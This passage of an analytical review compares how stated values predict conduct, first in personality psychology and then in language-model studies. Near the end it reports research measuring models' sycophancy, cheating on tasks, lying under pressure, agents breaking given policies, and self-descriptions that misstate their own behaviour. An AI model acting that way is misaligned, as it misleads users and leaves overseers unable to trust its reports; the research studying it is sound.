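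The same behaviour on two single occasions correlated at about 0.29, and averaging over occasions raised this to about 0.65, which is Epstein's effect. But different behaviours correlated at only about 0.08 on single occasions and about 0.13 after averaging. A student who came to class on time in September probably did so in November too, but her punctuality barely predicted whether she kept her room tidy. Dividing 0.13 by 0.65 gives a rough estimate of the correlation between different behaviours if each were measured without noise, which is still only 0.20.

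The aggregation formula explains why, once we allow acts in the same situation to be more alike than acts in different ones. Suppose acts on different days correlate at 0.40 in the same situation and acts in different situations correlate at 0.15. If we average a student's behaviour over twenty days in class and over twenty days in her dormitory, the two averages correlate at (20 × 0.15) / (1 + 19 × 0.40), or about 0.35. More days would raise this to 0.375 at most. If we instead observe one act in each of forty different situations and put twenty in each average, the correlation is 0.78 again, with the same number of acts. Extra days in one situation make us surer only of how she behaves there, so we need to observe more situations to be surer of how she behaves in general.

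Epstein's side still had a good answer, which was to average over the 19 measures as well as over the days. Given the average correlation of 0.13 among the measures, the formula predicts that their total would correlate at about 0.74 with a total of 19 other measures of the same kind. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, agree that averages over many situations show real and stable differences between people, and that these are useful for many purposes. They object to what the average leaves out. They compare relying on the average to knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on Tuesday.

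By this stage the two sides mostly agreed about the numbers. They disagreed about whether the variation that averaging removes is noise.

### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson treated variation in a person's behaviour as part of the trait. In studies published in 2001, he had people report several times a day how they had just been behaving, such as how talkative or organised they had been. Within a few weeks, the typical person had shown nearly every level of every trait. Introverts, for example, were sometimes outgoing. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one part of the reporting period to another, and some people consistently varied more than others.

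On this view, a trait is a distribution of momentary states, with a centre and a spread. Two people might both average 4 on a seven-point scale of talkativeness, though one stays between 3 and 5 and the other ranges from 1 to 7. A questionnaire on general talkativeness would give both the same score. A forecaster should guess 4 for each at any given moment, but expect to be much further off with the second.

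Fleeson's participants described their own behaviour, so some of the stability could be in how they see themselves. Their routines also repeat from week to week. A teacher who talks all day in class will have a high average for talkativeness every month, but this may be because of her timetable rather than her personality. The difference matters for predicting what she will be like in retirement, but not for predicting her next term.

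### If-then patterns at a summer camp

Mischel and Shoda suspected that much of the variation around a person's average follows a pattern. One child may be aggressive when adults tell him off and mild when other children tease him, while another does the reverse. If both have the same average, they get the same trait score. A description in the form "if A happens, he does X, but if B happens, he does Y" would tell them apart.

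Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) tested this at a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Findings about specific places, such as the dining hall or the woodwork class, would have been useless outside the camp. So the researchers first asked children and staff to describe other children, and noted any conditions in the descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers used these differences to choose five situations: another child teased or threatened the child, another child made a friendly approach, an adult gave praise, an adult gave a warning, or an adult gave a time-out.

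Observers then watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. For every situation, the researchers calculated how far each child's behaviour was above or below the camp's average. This removed the patterns that nearly all children share, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised, and left each child's own departures from them. The researchers computed this profile of departures twice, from two separate sets of encounters, and correlated each child's two profiles.

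These correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, whereas they would average zero if the variation were pure noise. Child 9 was much more aggressive than others after an adult's warning and less aggressive than others when a child approached in a friendly way, and this profile repeated with a correlation of 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way, and that profile repeated with a correlation of 0.49. The patterns for aggression and compliance also appeared among just the three unpleasant situations, so the children weren't only reacting to whether treatment was pleasant or unpleasant.

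A correlation over five points is very unstable for any one child, so the averages across children are better evidence. They show that if-then patterns exist but are modest and uneven. The pattern was weakest for friendly and helpful talk, the behaviour closest to what Schwartz calls benevolence. Among the unpleasant situations alone, the average correlation for this behaviour was not clearly different from zero.

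Mischel and Shoda explain the patterns with a model in which the features of a situation set off particular thoughts and feelings, which then set off others. The model includes how a person interprets the situation, what she expects to happen, and her feelings, goals, values, skills and plans. Because values are only one part of the model, someone can hold the same values everywhere and still act very differently in two situations that she interprets differently. A boy who cares about respect might shout at an adult who warns him, because he takes the warning as a humiliation, but laugh when a friend teases him. An observer who inferred his values from his conduct would infer different values in each situation.

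This may also explain why people think of themselves as consistent when the correlations are so low. Some of the Carleton students described themselves as consistently conscientious, and others as variable. Those who called themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. But Mischel and Shoda's reanalysis found that their if-then profiles repeated with a correlation of nearly 0.5, while those of the other students barely repeated. The self-described consistent students seem to have been right that their behaviour was predictable but wrong that it was uniform. The reanalysis covers only 63 people, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

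### Values in different roles, players in different games

Stated values also shift with the situation, as they did among the Austrian and South African students, though apparently less than conduct does. In *One and Not the Same*, Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012) found that the importance members of majority and minority groups in Israel and Germany gave to a value depended partly on which part of their lives they were rating. These ratings are still statements, not conduct, and people who rate the same values for one role after another can see that the researcher is comparing their answers.

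Computer games let researchers watch the same people act in two settings without asking them anything. In *Change is Hard*, Chen, Bisberg and colleagues (2026) followed 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 ranked matches of both League of Legends and Teamfight Tactics. In League, each player commits to one character before the match, so players benefit from mastering a few. In Teamfight Tactics, players build a team from units that the game offers at random, so they benefit from adapting. In line with this, players who varied their style more won slightly less often in League and more often in Teamfight Tactics.

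Chen and colleagues report that people who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other, even though one game rewards specialising and the other rewards varying. Players in the top 1% did move some way towards what their main game rewards. When the researchers trained a model to predict flexibility in League, flexibility in Teamfight Tactics was the second most useful input, ahead of the player's League win rate. When they predicted flexibility in Teamfight Tactics, League flexibility ranked fourth and win rate eleventh.

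Other figures in the study suggest that the two scores agree only loosely, which a ranking like this can't show. The best model used everything the researchers knew about the players and explained 22% of the differences between them in League flexibility. A simple linear model explained about 2%. If that model included the Teamfight Tactics score, as the list of features implies, the straight-line correlation between the two games can hardly be much above 0.15. The flexibility score is also crude, because in League it depends only on the share of matches a player spends on a favourite style, not on how varied the remaining matches are. The study is good evidence that something personal carries over between games with opposite incentives, but it doesn't overturn the low correlations that psychologists have found since 1928.

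### The dispute over character

Philosophers took up these findings because many in their field explain good conduct by good character. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, an honest person reliably acts honestly across the whole range of situations that call for it. In 1999 Gilbert Harman argued that social psychology gives us no reason to believe in character traits of this kind, and that we attribute them to people because we overlook how the situation affects what people do.

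Both sides discuss a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson. Seminary students walked to another building to give a talk, in some cases on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told they were late, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare.

John Doris developed the argument into a book. In its chapter *Character and Consistency*, he links having a trait to how a person would act under certain conditions. If we call someone friendly, we expect her to act that way when the occasion arises. He admits that it is hard to settle whether someone is friendly if shyness always stops her from showing it, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever says she is. Doris agrees that people differ in lasting ways and accepts local traits, such as being honest when marking one's own test, but he rejects global traits, such as being honest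 in general.

One good reply is that experiments like the one at the seminary observed each person only once. The seminary experiment shows that being late changes how many people help, but it can't show that any individual is inconsistent, because the most helpful students might have been the most helpful whether or not they were late. Only studies that follow the same people through several situations, as Hartshorne and May did, directly test for global traits.

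Gopal Sreenivasan and others have objected to those studies too, because the researchers decided what counted as honest. A child may believe that it is wrong to steal but right to lie for a friend, or that a coin left in a box belongs to nobody. Her conduct would look inconsistent to the researchers even though it followed a single principle of her own. Mischel and Shoda similarly warn that behaviour will vary meaninglessly across situations if the researcher picks features that don't matter to the people studied. This seems to me the best of the replies, but it means that a forecaster has to find out how each person sees each situation before using the word "honest" to predict anything.

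Defenders of virtue also point out that Aristotle never thought virtue was common. If few people are truly honest, low correlations among ordinary schoolchildren are what he would have expected. That may defend virtue as an ideal, but it implies that global traits are of little use for describing most people.

Epstein's averages are less useful here than in psychology. People don't call a treasurer honest because she leaves the money alone in most months. Her average is easy to predict, but her employers want to know whether there is any situation in which she would take the money.

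Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for a tangible gain, in situations that either encouraged or discouraged it, and had them fill in personality questionnaires. Both the situation and personality predicted who was dishonest, but the effects of personality differed from one situation to another. Public data on 5,757 people from several laboratories supported the same conclusion. So self-descriptions help predict real cheating, but how much they help depends on the situation.

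### What a summary of a person can contain

A list of a person's values or traits that specifies no conditions is best read as a forecast of their average behavior. "Maria is conscientious" can predict fairly well how she will compare with others over a year of varied tasks, but only weakly whether she will hand in a particular report on time. If the description is based only on her work, it will probably hold mainly at work.

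A better summary would add how much Maria varies and when she departs from her usual behaviour. An example would be "Maria is more reliable than most of her colleagues and steady from week to week, but she lets things slide when nobody is waiting for the result." The last clause is the most useful for predicting her behaviour in a new setting, because "nobody is waiting" can be true in an office, a kitchen or a sports club. Replacing that condition with "in the Tuesday meeting" would be just as accurate, but it would stop being useful if she changed jobs.

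Learning such conditions takes a lot of observation. The camp researchers needed 167 hours per child to find patterns whose correlation across occasions averaged less than 0.5, and they found little pattern in helpful behaviour. Most people have no such records, so the evidence often supports only an average with a realistic margin of error. The summary should include a condition only if it has also held on occasions other than the ones where it was first noticed.

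## How far apart are the values models state and the values they act on?

Researchers can collect far more choices from a language model than from a person. Huang and colleagues sent nine of their ten models 75,000 queries about everyday dilemmas, while each human participant answered about a hundred. They also used nearly the same procedure for people and models, which is unusual and lets us check whether a gap found in models appears in people too.

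### Making the dilemmas

The dilemmas began as Reddit posts from 2020 to 2025 in which people ask for advice or argue about right and wrong. Three language models screened the posts and voted to remove those with too little detail or complexity to allow different responses. The researchers kept 600 posts in each of five areas: work, money, education, relationships and ethics.

For each of these 3,000 posts, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten actions, one for every value on Schwartz's list. Each post's twenty actions became five questions with four options each, for 15,000 questions in total. No question offered the same value twice. In a sample of 50 questions, two experts tried to pick the action that matched a named value, and they chose the one written for that value 91.3% of the time.

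Five of the ten models came from American companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five from Chinese companies (Qwen-2.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5). Newer models have since surpassed all of them. The researchers also recruited 55 Americans and dropped eight who failed too many attention checks, leaving 47. Each participant filled in the values questionnaire and then worked through 120 dilemmas, including five attention checks and five repeats. The researchers expected this to take two hours.

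GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 therefore took a test that they had helped to write. A check on four models found no general preference for options written by either model, but the wording of the options could still have skewed the choices. People and models could choose only among actions that these two models had offered as expressions of a value. If the two tended to make the power option sound bossy and the benevolence option sound sensible, nearly everyone would avoid power, whatever they valued. In the dilemma about the bouncy castle, one option begins "Use your position as a parent to insist", though many people who like having influence would use it more tactfully.

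### One dilemma, two scores

Suppose a participant called Ruth fills in the questionnaire and then answers the bouncy castle dilemma. Her ratings averaged 4.6 for the tradition portraits and 4.1 for all 40 portraits. Her centred score for tradition is therefore 0.5, so she states that tradition matters to her more than most values do.

In the dilemma, Ruth chooses to propose a meeting with the boy's father rather than give the reminder about family traditions. Each question offers four of the ten values, so a tradition option appears in about 43 of her 107 scored dilemmas. If she picks it nine times, that is 8.4% of her choices. Someone choosing at random would pick each value 10% of the time, so her enacted score for tradition is −1.6 percentage points. If she had also chosen the reminder here, her score would have been −0.7. Repeating this for the other nine values gives ten pairs of stated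 and enacted scores, and the correlation between them is Ruth's profile correlation.

The researchers scored the models the same way but with much more data. Each model filled in the questionnaire 50 times, with the portraits in a new order each time, and answered each dilemma under five versions of the instructions.

In all five versions, the model had to give the best or most appropriate action, whereas questionnaire respondents rate how much a portrait resembles them. A woman who loves novelty can say so and still think a worried parent should arrange a calm conversation. So what Huang and colleagues call an enacted value is, at least for the models, a judgement about what somebody else should do.

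### What 0.41 and 0.32 compare

The correlations between stated and enacted values, 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, were calculated from average profiles. Huang and colleagues averaged the questionnaire scores of all 47 people into one profile, averaged their choices into another, and correlated the two. The 0.41 therefore measures how well the group's average answers matched its average choices, not how well a typical participant's answers matched her own choices.

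The paper calls the models' figure a "mean correlation", which could be the average of ten correlations. The models' profiles were so similar that both methods should give much the same result.

People differ a lot from one another, so it matters a great deal whether a correlation is calculated from averages or across individuals. Although the correlation between the averages is only 0.41, participants who rate security higher than others do might also choose it more often. Only a correlation across participants for each value would show whether they do.

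Each figure is also calculated from only ten pairs of numbers. If the ten values were a random sample from a longer list, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.83 for people and from about −0.39 to 0.79 for models. The ten values are Schwartz's whole list, so these intervals are only a rough guide. Still, the 0.09 difference between the figures is far too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

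The rest of the matrix is more informative.

| Average profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People's choices and models' choices | 0.99 |
| People's questionnaire answers and models' questionnaire answers | 0.91 |
| People's questionnaire answers and people's choices | 0.41 |
| Models' questionnaire answers and models' choices | 0.32 |

Value profiles differ only slightly between people and models, but a lot between the questionnaire and the dilemmas. For example, people's questionnaire answers are much closer to the models' answers than to people's own choices. This pattern is easier to explain if the two instruments measure different things than if the gap comes mainly from a weakness in each agent, such as hypocrisy or poor self-knowledge. However, models learn from human writing, so they could have picked up a real human inconsistency, and these four numbers can't rule that out.

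The models chose the ten values at far more similar rates than people did, and their questionnaire answers were almost as similar. The answers of nearly all pairs of models correlated above 0.85, though Gemini's correlated with the other models' at only 0.70 on average.

This contrast is probably real, but the study exaggerates it. Most models answered 15,000 different questions, while each person answered 107. The researchers calculate that the rate at which a person picks a value when it is on offer could be off by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Scoring each model on only 107 questions would have made the comparison fairer. Models with the same rates may also make different decisions. For example, two models could each choose tradition 8% of the time but in different dilemmas.

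### Picking out a value and holding it

Four of the models did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who holds a value than when asked only to pick the option that expressed it. The largest drop on any single value was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance" and treat it as another case of models knowing a value but being unwilling to act on it.

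Unwillingness is only one possible explanation for the drop. A person who values tradition might well respond to the bouncy castle by proposing a meeting, because a quiet talk may protect the family better than a lecture about its customs. A model that predicted this would be marked wrong, since the researchers counted only the option labelled "tradition" as correct. The drop may therefore partly reflect predictions that allow for more ways of acting on a value than the scoring does.

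The drop reached 10% when the researchers looked only at questions the model had answered correctly without a role. But the model's score on those questions started at 100%, so it could only stay level or fall. If some of the correct answers were lucky, the score would fall on a second attempt even without a role. Repeating the questions without the role would show how much of the 10% drop the role caused.

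### What researchers count as an act

Choosing an option in a hypothetical case is very different from conduct, since no real parent received the advice and so no child was affected. Other researchers have varied both the statement and the act.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, also measured action as a choice between written options, but matched the stated value more closely to that choice. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to make 132 settings. In each setting, they asked a model to imagine it came from that country and say how far it agreed with each of 56 values. Separately, the model chose between two actions written by a language model, one in favour of the value and one against it. They applied this procedure, which they call ValueActionLens, to seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4,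 Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The statement and the choice concern the same country and topic, so a change of setting is less likely to explain a mismatch. Some of the mismatches are still doubtful. In one, a model playing an Indian worker disagreed with "social power", then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but most people would describe those actions as managing a team. In another, a model playing a religious American agreed with loyalty, then chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them. The wording contrasted this criticism with unwavering support in every instance, which is more than loyalty requires.

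Human raters from nine of the countries judged 88% of a sample of 90 actions to reflect the intended attitude to the value. Actions like the other 12% could account for a fair number of the mismatches. One of the researchers also checked 7,106 mismatches for potential harm, and the resulting table lists 480, mostly cases of discrimination.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) uses a framework called VALDI to measure the values models act on through the advice they write. The study used 4,941 requests for guidance, many of them GPT-4o's rewordings of the same underlying dilemmas. For each request, the model first stated whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values, then wrote a reply. A second model identified which values the reply touched on, and a third judged whether the reply favoured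 or opposed them.

Written advice is closer to what assistants usually do than a multiple-choice answer is, and giving it to a user is arguably a real action for a chatbot, but no user received the advice here. The prompts also defined the values for the model before it replied, which ordinary users don't do. The result depends on the models that coded the replies. Their agreement with human coders, after allowing for chance, was about 0.62, where 1 is perfect, so some of the apparent gap is coding error.

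In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) studied principles instead of Schwartz's values. They wrote 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and 124 specific cases that forced a choice between two options. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. It then read about someone who had contributed 5% less than others but insisted on equal bonuses, and it had to choose that person's reason. GPT-4.1 answered that the person wanted to maximise their pay when the case described a colleague, but that performance is hard to measure when the case described "you".

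This looks a lot like human self-serving bias, but the specific question is about people's motives and the general one is about fair pay, so the answers don't contradict each other. Other pairs of questions have the same weakness. For example, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, then declined to swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count that as abandoning a utilitarian principle, but the model had only endorsed sacrificing one life for five.

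In one example, GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner first as Peter and then as Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter. As Peter it chose the more attractive candidate, and as Kate it chose the one who earned more. When asked for its reasons, it cited compatibility and stability and never mentioned gender, the only difference between Peter and Kate.

Gu and colleagues asked each question in a new session because they found that a model tends to give answers consistent with its earlier ones in the same chat. They therefore measured the gap between answers from separate conversations. The gap could be smaller when a user asks about a principle and then about a case in the same chat.

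### Whether reasoning first helps

Thinking before acting might help people remember their values and follow them. Rakshit and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models by collecting two replies to each request. The model wrote the first reply immediately and the second after working through four required steps of reasoning. The table shows how closely the replies agreed with the model's stated values on the same 500 requests. Higher scores mean closer agreement, and the last column gives the score expected from random labels.

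| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Reasoning lowered agreement in three models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. The drops are small in absolute terms, but they equal roughly a quarter to a third of each model's advantage over random labels. Gemini 3 Flash is the newest of the four, so reasoning may not lower agreement in more recent models, but one exception is too little evidence to tell.

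Rakshit and colleagues compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its final replies to find where values were lost. GPT-4o often raised power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It kept security and universalism more often. The researchers call this pattern "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but does not align the model's actions with its stated values.

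That name implies that the original statement was right and the advice was wrong. But a sensible adviser also considers things that she then decides not to mention. If a man asks whether to report his boss, she can reasonably think about his career and then write mainly about his safety. Rakshit and colleagues measured whether the advice matched the model's first statement, and advice can move away from that statement because it has improved. Whether the change makes the advice better or worse, someone who uses the statement to predict the advice will be wrong.

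They also tried to close the gap. Correcting GPT-4o's reasoning barely helped, but having other models check and rewrite the finished reply raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.58 after two rounds. They used the same coding method to guide the rewriting and score the result, so the scores may overstate the improvement. However, in a blind comparison, human judges chose the rewritten replies as the better match for the stated values about two-thirds of the time when they had a preference.

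### Why the sizes can't be compared

| Study | What the model stated | What counted as an act | Measure | Result for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | likeness to 40 portraits, with no setting | choosing one of four written actions | correlation across ten values | 0.32 |
| Shen and colleagues | agreement with 56 values, by country and topic | choosing one of two written actions | F1 score | 0.18 to 0.56 |
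| Rakshit and colleagues | which values to encourage in this dilemma | writing advice | average F1 over three labels | 0.44 to 0.48 without reasoning |
| Gu and colleagues | a general principle | choosing one of two options in a specific case | change in how often the principle wins | 0.36 and 0.37 |

A higher number means a smaller gap in the first three rows but a larger gap in the last. Even the two F1 scores can't be compared directly, because one is for two labels and the other is an average over three.

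Shen and colleagues' results show how much the choice of measure matters. Their F1 score treats disagreement with a value as the thing to detect. If *d* is the number of cases in which the model both disagrees with a value and picks the action against it, and *m* is the number of mismatches, then

F1 = 2*d* / (2*d* + *m*)

The formula leaves out cases in which the model agrees with a value and acts in favour of it, which make up most of the data. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.56, even though its statements and choices agreed in 85% of pairs (all but 1,144 of 7,392). Mismatches ranged from 14% to 19% of pairs across the seven models.

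The 85% also makes GPT-4o mini's statements look more predictive than they are. The F1 score implies a *d* of roughly 740, which means the model picked the action in favour of the value about 84% of the time. Always guessing that action would therefore have been about as accurate as following the model's statements. The statements were still informative, since GPT-4o mini picked the opposing action about 7% of the time when it agreed with a value and about half the time when it disagreed.

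The gap also varied by country. GPT-4o mini's F1 score was 0.67 when it answered as an American and 0.47 when it answered as a Filipino. Llama 3.3 scored 0.52 for France and 0.30 for Uganda. A single score for either model would therefore be misleading for some countries.

Rakshit and colleagues' scores have a similar problem because they count silence about a value as neutrality. If a model states that its advice should encourage six values but its short reply covers only three, the other three count as mismatches. Their second measure, the average distance between statement and reply, suggests a smaller gap. For GPT-4o it was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about three values in ten being off by one step, such as from "encourage" to "neutral".

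Gu and colleagues asked each general question in 11 wordings and recorded how often the model endorsed the principle, then how often it followed the principle in specific cases. The deviation is the difference between the two rates. In their example, a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 wordings (82%) and follows it in 5 of 10 cases (50%), so the deviation is 0.32. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

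The two models looked quite different on a second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 0.70 and 0.42. This measure grows when a model does something that its first set of answers made unlikely. It doesn't measure what happens inside the model, and it is extremely sensitive to answers that are nearly unanimous, so it doesn't support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. Suppose a model endorses a principle in all 11 wordings and follows it in half the cases. Gu and colleagues' version of the formula gives a divergence of 1.20. If the model instead endorses the principle in 10 of the 11 wordings and its conduct differs from that by the same 50 percentage points, the divergence is 0.34, less than a third as large.

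Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the scores because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. It did make choices in specific cases. When a model states no principle, there is nothing to compare with its choices, so the gap can't be measured and its answers don't help predict its conduct.

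## What can be predicted from a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4?

Calling a correlation "weak" doesn't tell a forecaster how often she will be right. Suppose that people who say they value benevolence more than others do also act on it more, with a between-agent correlation of 0.41. Pick two of them at random and bet that the one with the higher stated score also has the higher score for conduct. If both scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of winning is

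*P* = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

Of two people, the one who scores higher on one measure has a 63% chance of also scoring higher on the other if the correlation is 0.41, and a 60% chance if it is 0.32, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) shows how to convert any correlation into such a probability. It gives an example that *CL* (Wuensch, 2015) repeats. The heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

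The arcsine comes from the angle between two arrows drawn from the centre of a circle, one for statements and one for conduct. The cosine of that angle is *r*. Each pair of people corresponds to a random direction from the centre. Person A has the higher stated score if that direction lies within 90° of the statement arrow, and the higher conduct score if it lies within 90° of the conduct arrow. At a correlation of 0.41, the arrows are 66° apart, so the person with the higher stated score has the lower conduct score in 66/180, or 37%, of pairs.

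The 63% is an average over all pairs. The chance rises to 74% if one person's stated score is two standard deviations above the other's, and falls to 56% if the gap is only half a standard deviation.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance explained, about 17% for 0.41 and 10% for 0.32. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, consider squaring misleading, and it does make stated values sound nearly useless for guessing which of two agents will score higher, even when that guess is right 63% of the time. Stated values help even less in forecasting an agent's actual score, where they reduce the typical error by only 9% at 0.41 and 5% at 0.32.

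### Why a profile correlation gives no such odds

The bet compares two agents, so it needs a between-agent correlation. The 0.41 and 0.32 that Huang and colleagues report are profile correlations across ten values. At most, they could support a bet that a group will more often choose whichever of two values it rates higher.

In this invented example, each cell gives an agent's stated score for a value out of 6, then how often the agent chose it.

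| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5.5, 52% | 3.5, 30% | 1.5, 18% | 0.99 |
| Boris | 5.0, 46% | 3.0, 36% | 2.5, 18% | 0.88 |
| Carla | 4.5, 52% | 4.0, 36% | 2.0, 12% | 0.98 |
| Between-agent correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Each agent's choices closely follow its own statements, but differences between the agents' statements don't predict differences in their choices. Ana rates benevolence one point higher than Carla does, yet both choose it 52% of the time. The profile correlations are high because all three agents put benevolence first and power last in both their statements and their choices.

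Psychologists call a profile's resemblance to the group average its normativeness. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, argues that researchers need to separate normativeness from what is distinctive about a person. One simple method is to subtract the group's average for each value before correlating. Ana's stated scores become +0.5, 0 and −0.5, her choices become +2, −4 and +2 percentage points, and her profile correlation falls from 0.99 to 0. The same happens to Boris and Carla. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* uses a version of this method to compare people's self-ratings with observers' ratings, and also rescales the traits to have the same spread.

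A low profile correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose the dilemmas made the security option sensible for everyone, so each person chose it 20 percentage points more often. The profile correlations would change, but the between-agent correlation for security would stay the same.

### How little ten values can settle

The interval given earlier for the profile correlation of 0.41, from −0.30 to 0.83, is wide because the correlation is calculated across only ten values. The calculation converts *r* to *z* = arctanh(*r*), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is 0.44 and, with ten values, the margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.74. Converting 0.44 ± 0.74 back to correlations gives the interval. A correlation of 0.41 would need about 24 values for its interval to exclude zero. Recruiting more people would make the ten averages more precise but wouldn't add any values. A between-agent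 correlation does become more precise with each extra participant, and with Huang's 47 people an observed 0.41 would have an interval from 0.14 to 0.62.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports between-agent correlations for models, but for habits of behaviour rather than Schwartz's values. Each of 25 models answered 300 questions about itself 30 times, then responded to 20 ordinary user prompts. Human raters judged a sample of the responses on five traits, such as how cautious or long-winded the model was. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the ratings at 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. At a correlation of 0.09, a bet that whichever of two models describes itself as higher on a trait will also be rated higher wins 53% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as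 far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average.

The best of the five traits was verbosity, at 0.40. But with only 25 models its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

### Correcting for noise

If we know the reliability of both measures, we can estimate what the correlation between them would be without noise:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of statement × reliability of conduct)

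With an observed correlation of 0.41 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, this gives 0.41/√0.56, or about 0.55.

Correcting for unreliable ratings can help to explain a low correlation. Contreras estimated that the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, and the corrected correlation for that trait is 0.71. The ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, and the correction only changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18. So noisy ratings may well obscure a real link for verbosity, but they can't explain why models describe their own guardedness so badly.

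The correction doesn't improve anyone's forecasts. A forecaster has only the imperfect questionnaire, so if she predicts which of two agents will score higher on an equally noisy measure of conduct, she will still be right 63% of the time, not the 68% that a correlation of 0.55 would give. If she cares about conduct averaged over a long period, she can fairly correct for the noise in the conduct measure alone, which gives 0.41/√0.7, or 0.49. She would need a less noisy questionnaire to gain the rest of the increase to 0.55.

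Dividing by a number below 1 also widens the interval around a correlation. The corrected interval for verbosity runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They are often related when people report both their values and their behaviour, and the correction then enlarges a correlation that was already too high.

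### When other models predict a model better than it does

Language models pose a further problem because they behave so alike. The choices of Huang's models correlated at 0.99 or more, so one model's rates account for at least 98% of the variation in another's. That leaves at most 2% for the second model's own statements to explain.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether this holds for other kinds of conduct. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, through nine tests of behaviour such as discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each test had many conditions. In a sycophancy test, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. They correlated predicted rates with measured rates across conditions.

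| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's conduct |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's statement about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
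| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but a model's answers about itself predicted its conduct no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted its conduct better than its own description did.

Similarity between models can't be the only reason that their self-descriptions failed to predict their conduct. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of a model's conduct as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation with other models' average conduct and *c* is the highest correlation that noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the share is 0.44. It was about 0.04 on a test of ability, where models found the same subjects hard, so a model's statement could hardly have added anything there. But it reached about 0.97 on tests of whether agents with tools broke the policies they were given.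 On one of these, neither other models' conduct (−0.09) nor the model's own statement (0.01) helped to predict what it did. Some model-specific conduct may also be impossible for any model to report.

How similar models appear also depends on which models and situations a researcher picks. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that the values Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed were largely unrelated, while models from the same company were more alike. A forecaster should therefore compare a model with others from the same company as well as with models in general.

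The evidence is mixed on whether a model is a better source of information about its own behaviour than another model is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with explanations. It replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the replacement was less useful for predicting the original model's behaviour. However, explaining an answer just given is easier than describing one's conduct in general, which goal summaries depend on.

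### What a statement adds

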